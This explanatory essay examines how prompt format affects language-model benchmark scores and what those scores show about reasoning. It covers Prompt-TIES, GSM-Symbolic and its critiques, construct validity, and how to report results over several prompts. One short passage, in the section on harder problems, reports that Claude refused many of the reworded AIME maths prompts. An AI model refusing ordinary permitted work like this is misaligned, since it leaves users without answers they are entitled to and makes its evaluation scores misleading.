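Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), offers an explanation of why training on mixed templates may bring so little stability. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error. Sadrieh compared the gradients from different templates of the same examples in Llama-3.2-1B. For 57% of the weights, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancelled about a fifth of their size. The conflict was strongest in the first layers, which Sadrieh thinks are closest to the surface form of the text.

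His main remedy, Prompt-TIES, adapts a method for combining separately trained models. For each template, it first sets the smallest 20% of the weight changes to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose four templates produce changes of +0.6, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.1 to one weight, all large enough to keep. Their ordinary average is +0.1. The positive changes have the larger total, so Prompt-TIES uses their average, +0.4.

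Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with tasks and templates that had not appeared in training. He measured how much the score for a single example varied across templates, leaving out examples that a model got wrong every time. On the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved this variance. Unlike Liu and colleagues' results, this is direct evidence that the gain carries over to unseen templates. However, the test used templates that people had worded differently, not isolated changes in punctuation or spacing.

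The gap between the best and worst template did not shrink in the same way. The two measures can change differently because the best template often varies between examples. Averages over a dataset then hide much of the instability, as they did in the answers that students checked for Hua and colleagues. More consistent answers are also not always better. Sadrieh examined six examples on which Llama-3.2-1B was still very unstable after ordinary training with mixed templates. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer in every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

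Simpler training on randomly mixed templates gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but only average stability. A penalty for inconsistent answers worked best on Llama-3.1-8B, but made both Qwen models less stable than any other method did. Seleznyov and colleagues had also found such a penalty unhelpful, so it seems unreliable.

Prompt-TIES no longer had an advantage on the two models with 8 billion weights. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which he used only for these larger models, because LoRA's added weights may not line up in a way that lets the method combine them one by one. But the variance was also several times lower on the larger models than on the small ones with every training method, so there was less to improve. Training an 8-billion-weight model in full, or a small one with LoRA, would separate the two explanations.

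## What a benchmark score shows about reasoning

Training can make a model's answers consistent across prompt templates but still leave some of them wrong. Most people who look up a benchmark score, though, want to know whether a model that gets 90% on a reasoning test can reason. The score is too high as a measure of reasoning if the model can get it by using a shortcut, and too low if the prompt format kept the model from giving correct answers it could otherwise have given.

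### How much one answer is worth

Suppose a model either works out what the sentences mean (*R*) or follows the overlap rule (*O*). Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two after an answer *a*:

$$\frac{P(R \mid a)}{P(O \mid a)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(a \mid R)}{P(a \mid O)}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how far the answer should shift anyone's opinion. A ratio of 1 shifts nothing.

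In MNLI, the overlap rule is right on 89% of the pairs it covers. If a reasoner is right on 95% of them, it is only about 1.07 times as likely as the rule to get a given pair right (0.95/0.89). Someone who thought a model was equally likely to be reasoning or using the rule would, after one right answer, move from 50% to just under 52% in favour of reasoning. Even a score of 95 out of 100 is only about 9.5 times as likely from a reasoner, because the rule is more likely to produce each of the five errors.

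Some pairs, such as the swapped sentences in HANS, are built so that the rule gives the wrong answer. A model that strictly follows the rule gets all of them wrong, but a less strict follower might answer correctly 5% of the time. If a model that reasons answers correctly 95% of the time, it is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely as the rule follower to get one question right. It is 361 times as likely to get two right, so two well-chosen questions can provide stronger evidence than a hundred ordinary ones.

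The ratio compares only the explanations someone has thought of. A model that nearly always answers "non-entailment" would also get the swapped sentences right. To rule it out, the tester can check whether a model correctly answers both an entailed and a non-entailed pair. A reasoner gets both right about 90% of the time, while a model that almost always gives the same answer does so only about 5% of the time. Using both kinds of pair still doesn't rule out a model that has learned the test's own sentence patterns, as BERT partly did after training on HANS-like pairs.

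Format problems weaken wrong answers as evidence of guessing. If a format makes nine in ten replies unreadable, whatever the model knows, and the scorer marks those replies wrong, the accuracy of a model that reasons drops from 95% to 9.5%, and that of a model that guesses between two labels drops from 50% to 5%. Without the format problem, a wrong answer is strong evidence of guessing because it is only 0.1 times as likely to come from the reasoner as from the guesser (0.05/0.50). With the problem, that ratio rises to about 0.95 (0.905/0.95), so a wrong answer provides almost no evidence. A right answer is still 1.9 times as likely to come from the reasoner.

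### Competence and performance

Researchers disagree about what models' strange successes and failures show. Webson and Pavlick drew a sceptical conclusion from the successes. If T0++ scores 78% when the prompt asks about grammar and about the same with a proper instruction, the second score is no evidence that it used the instruction. This is hard to dispute, but the 78% is still evidence of some skill at inference. Doing well with irrelevant instructions doesn't show that a model understands nothing, because people did well with them too.

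In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argued that a machine may fail a test even if it has the ability being tested. The distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions, comes from linguistics. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence, for example, still knows the grammar. Firestone recommended putting people and machines under the same constraints before concluding anything from a difference between them.

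Phi-4's unreadable JSON answers fit his argument well, since the same model answered the same questions far better in another format. But anyone can use the argument to excuse any failure unless the model has to show the ability in some setting. Evaluators can also easily abuse it by trying many formats and reporting the best score, which will reflect some luck as well as competence.

People are also swayed by things that should not matter. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta et al., 2022) reported that both people and large models judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. For example, "All dogs are mammals, some mammals are pets, so some dogs are pets" sounds fine but is invalid. If such errors proved that models cannot reason, they would prove the same of people. But people and models may make the same error for different reasons,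 and some format effects, such as accuracy rising from 4% to 83% when two colons are removed, seem unlikely in people.

Stable answers do not prove that a model is reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes models that sometimes solved school mathematics problems without any written reasoning, perhaps because they had memorised the answers. The paper tests for memorisation with two kinds of edit. One slightly changes a problem's meaning, so a model that reasons should change its answer, while one that has memorised the problem may repeat the old answer. The other is a paraphrase, which should not affect a model that reasons but may cause one that relies on memory to fail. The first edit is more informative, because a model that has memorised a problem might still recognise it when paraphrased, and would then get full marks on a test that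 only rewards unchanged answers.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

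| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offer evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compare it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Require a structured output format such as JSON, at least in part | 21.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged that 47.8% of the definitions concerned a concept whose meaning is contested. The percentages are approximate because they depend on judgment calls. On 46 articles that two people coded, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

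Much of Bean and colleagues' advice to benchmark designers concerns format. They recommend testing separately whether a model can produce the required format, allowing retries, checking the program that extracts answers, and including reworded versions of the questions. The sampling of questions also affects what a score shows. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and a good score there does not predict how a model handles awkward ones.

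Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. The benchmark's stated purpose is to probe informal reasoning, and it marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the right number. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics but are more doubtful when people treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning in general. That distinction seems right, since a score of 95% can be good evidence that a model can do school mathematics but weak evidence that it can reason logically in general.

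One way to check the wide claim is to compare tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from psychology. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). In its simplest form, the underlying model treats the score of model *i* on test *j* as

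$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where θ is the ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and ε is everything else. The trouble is that "everything else" may include skill with a format. If two tests both demand a boxed answer within 50 tokens, models that cannot produce one will fail both, and the scores will agree for a reason that has nothing to do with mathematics. Agreement is better evidence when the tests look different.

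### New numbers in old problems

A more direct approach is to alter problems that models already solve. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, all of which are now old, using eight worked examples and chain-of-thought prompting. A model that had memorised the original problems should do worse on the new versions.

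Many models scored lower on the new sets, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. Changing names affected scores less than changing numbers did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was above the centre of the model's scores on the 50 new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that test questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesize that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training.

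Part of their case rests on variation that any imperfect solver would show. Gemma-2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart, which they find surprising because every set requires the same reasoning. But each set has only 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score on a set is 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets would be about 18 points apart by chance. Chance would produce a smaller gap if some templates were always easy and others always hard, but a gap of 12 or 15 points is not surprising. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the paper as its case study of how evaluations should handle statistics.

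The drop in average accuracy has similar problems. All 21 models answered the same 100 original problems, so they would all have benefited if those problems happened to have easy numbers. The new numbers do tend to be larger, even though Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the ranges close. Once the analysis allows for some questions being harder than others, only eight of 20 open models show a statistically significant change, and the larger numbers explain the change in some of those eight. Arithmetic errors with large numbers are weak evidence that a model cannot reason.

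They also made problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, or $31 in all. The next version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, bringing the total to $24, and the last adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, bringing it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, by more each time. If every step had the same chance of an error, each drop would be slightly smaller than the last. But the added steps may not be equally hard, and a conditional discount is probably harder than another price.

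### Clauses that should not matter

The most quoted result comes from adding an irrelevant clause to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o.

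Perhaps the models treated every detail in a question as if it were there for a reason, as people often do. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this on the older GPT-4o and two newer Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the clauses from its original study, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. With all of these clauses included, accuracy fell by an amount similar to the 2024 drop. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and kept only the 117 it judged truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

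One of the clauses that GPT-5.5 rejected says that a review had turned three of a player's three-point baskets into two-pointers, which could change the total. Faulty questions therefore caused some of the drop, but it is less clear how much. One clause that passed says that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, which would hardly tempt anyone to do arithmetic. If the filter removed the tempting clauses along with the ambiguous ones, the drop would disappear even in a model that reasons badly. The two judges also agreed poorly, with GPT-5.5 keeping 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus 36%, though the drop vanished with either selection. A test of 117 questions could miss a true drop of three or four points, but not one of 30 points.

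The kiwi problem is not very ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two small models eight solved problems whose solutions correctly ignored a similar clause. The examples made the rule fairly clear, yet Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Confusion about what the questioner meant therefore doesn't fully explain those two models' errors. The 2026 results give little support for extending this conclusion to stronger models.

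### Edits that change the task

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided leaked test questions by training models from scratch on an artificial task. The model receives a string of letters and one or more operations. The operation F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A P P L becomes N C C Y. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so A P P L becomes P P L A. The model writes the intermediate string as its reasoning, then the answer.

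Their format experiment alters tokens in the question. They also ran it on two existing models after fine-tuning them on the task, and measured how often the output was exactly right:

| Noise level | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 17.7% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

These would be dramatic figures for a change of format. But most of the edits change the problem. Take A P P L with F2 applied twice, for which the answer is P L A P, and let # stand for an unknown token:

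| Edit | Question becomes | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | A P # P L | Same answer, if the model knows to ignore # |
| Delete | A P L | The right answer is now L A P |
| Modify | A # P L | Nobody can recover the missing letter |

A deletion can also remove an operation. In the failure that Zhao and colleagues print, the question has lost one of its two operations, so the model must solve a one-step problem after training only on two-step ones. This tests problem length, which they study separately. Insertion comes closest to a format change, and it hurt performance most, but the noise token never appeared in training, so the models could not have learned that it was meaningless.

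Changes to the other tokens, which are neither letters nor operations, had less effect. These changes are the closest in the experiment to moving a colon in a prompt, so this result counts against the claim that format alone breaks the reasoning. The other experiments are sounder. A model trained on strings of four letters got no strings of three or five letters right, which is good evidence that models trained on a narrow task learn only a narrow skill. It is much weaker evidence about models that have learned from a large share of the world's text. Fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B on a single artificial format for 24,000 steps makes it more like the small models, because this training is also narrow.

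### Harder problems and newer models

Later tests start from harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed text changes to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The leading commercial models mostly kept their accuracy, while open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of theirs on average, and up to 100% under some changes. Claude was the exception among the leading models because it refused many of the altered prompts. Refusals earn no points, so a table of scores would not distinguish them from mathematical errors.

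*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) begins with problems that a model solves every time and rewrites them in seven ways, including new names, typos, distracting details and an added premise that makes the problem impossible. With *a*₀ as the original accuracy and *a*_φ as the accuracy on rewrites of type φ, the largest drop is

$$\Delta = \max_{\phi}\,(a_0 - a_\phi)$$

A solution counts as "robust" if Δ is at most 0.10 and "spurious" if it is at least 0.25. The impossible problems are a good addition because a model that just repeats a familiar solution will give a number when it should report that no solution exists.

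The other label, "spurious", is too strong, however, because a model that assumes every problem has a solution may still have solved the original properly. Δ is also sensitive to chance because it is the largest of seven drops. If each type had ten rewrites and a model had a 95% chance of getting each one right, Δ would exceed 0.10 nearly half the time.

### Computer-checked proofs

Most of these tests treat a short final answer as evidence of reasoning, though a model might reach that answer in some other way. This is much less likely with a formal proof, which the model writes in a language that a program can check. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, so a surface cue in the question isn't enough to produce one that passes. A sound idea can fail because of bad syntax, but that can only make a model look worse than it is. A person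 still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a new problem. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean and combined a language model with a search through possible proof steps, so the search could explain its success. A year later, however, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of six new Olympiad problems in ordinary language, and the contest's graders marked those proofs correct.

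Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and they stress novelty to exclude memorised solutions. By that definition, both systems reasoned. They may have recombined steps from their training, as mathematicians also do. The general hypothesis that language models cannot reason logically is therefore false, even if it was true of the models of 2024.

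The proofs show less about reliability. People first had to translate the 2024 problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then took up to three days on some of them. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

The proofs are strong evidence of what some models can do, but they don't show how often any model does it on tasks without a checker. A checker discards failed attempts, but someone who asks about a medical symptom gets one answer that no program has verified. The proofs also don't show whether Gemini would misread "The senator near the lawyer danced" in a quick reply, or change an answer about values when the prompt's layout changes. AlphaProof is also a specialised system, unlike the models most people use.

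### Reporting more than one prompt

For ordinary benchmarks, the obvious remedy is to test several prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues called for this in *State of What Art?* (2024) and argued that the right way to summarize the scores depends on who will use them. A developer who can tune the prompt for one product may care about the best score, while someone comparing models in general needs the average.

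The choice makes a visible difference. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under 12 prompts. It gets 80 always right, 10 always wrong, and 10 right under exactly six of the prompts:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 85% |
| Best wording of each question | 90% |
| Worst wording of each question | 80% |
| Spread between whole prompts | 0 to 10 points |
| Average disagreement between two prompts | 0.055 |

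The spread depends on whether the ten unstable questions flip together or cancel out, but the measure in the last row does not. That measure comes from *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It is the chance that the model is right on a question under one of two prompts and wrong under the other, averaged over all questions. Zhuo and colleagues treat values below 0.1 as robust.

That measure misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, avoid this problem by ignoring whether answers are correct. They take the model's response to one wording and calculate how much its probability changes, per token, under another wording. Their index can detect a shift even when the response stays the same, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

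Testing many prompts in full is expensive. PromptEval, which Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests each prompt on only some of the questions and estimates the rest. In its simplest version, the probability that a model answers question *j* correctly under prompt *i* is

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where θ is how well the prompt works and β is how hard the question is. Each answer thus helps to estimate both a prompt and a question. Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of MMLU scores over 100 templates at about the cost of testing two templates in full. This version assumes that a good prompt helps on every question. It can describe the scores of whole prompts well and still be wrong about which answers will flip.

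In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao and colleagues argued for reporting the lower limit of a model's performance, which they measured by scoring it on the worst of several equivalent wordings of each request. Llama-2-70B-chat's score fell as low as 9.38%, about 45 points below its score on the best wordings. This measure suits applications where one bad answer can do serious harm. But random errors also lower the score, even when wording has no effect. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently for each of ten wordings, would get all ten right on only 35% of questions. A worst-prompt score should therefore be reported with the number of wordings and a control that repeats a single wording the same number of times.

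Practice has lagged behind these proposals. Chatterjee and colleagues noted in 2024 that announcements of widely used models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity. Ulurmak and Kurban found in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that organisations still use different protocols, judges and numbers of attempts in safety testing, which makes their results hard to compare. Some independent researchers do better. *Brittlebench* reports results for 15 changes to each question, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* gives error margins that account for several questions coming from the same template. These examples do not show how many developers now publish results for more than one prompt.

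Testing one fixed prompt is sometimes enough. A company that will always use the same prompt in its product should test that prompt, repeating the test if the answers vary. A single prompt can also support a comparison between models when the gap is much larger than the usual effect of format. Excluding majority voting, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 had average spreads of 3 to 5 points across formats, so a 20-point lead between two such models would probably remain if the format changed. Format could account for a two-point lead, and leads that small are common at the top of old benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, with the best models' scores close together.
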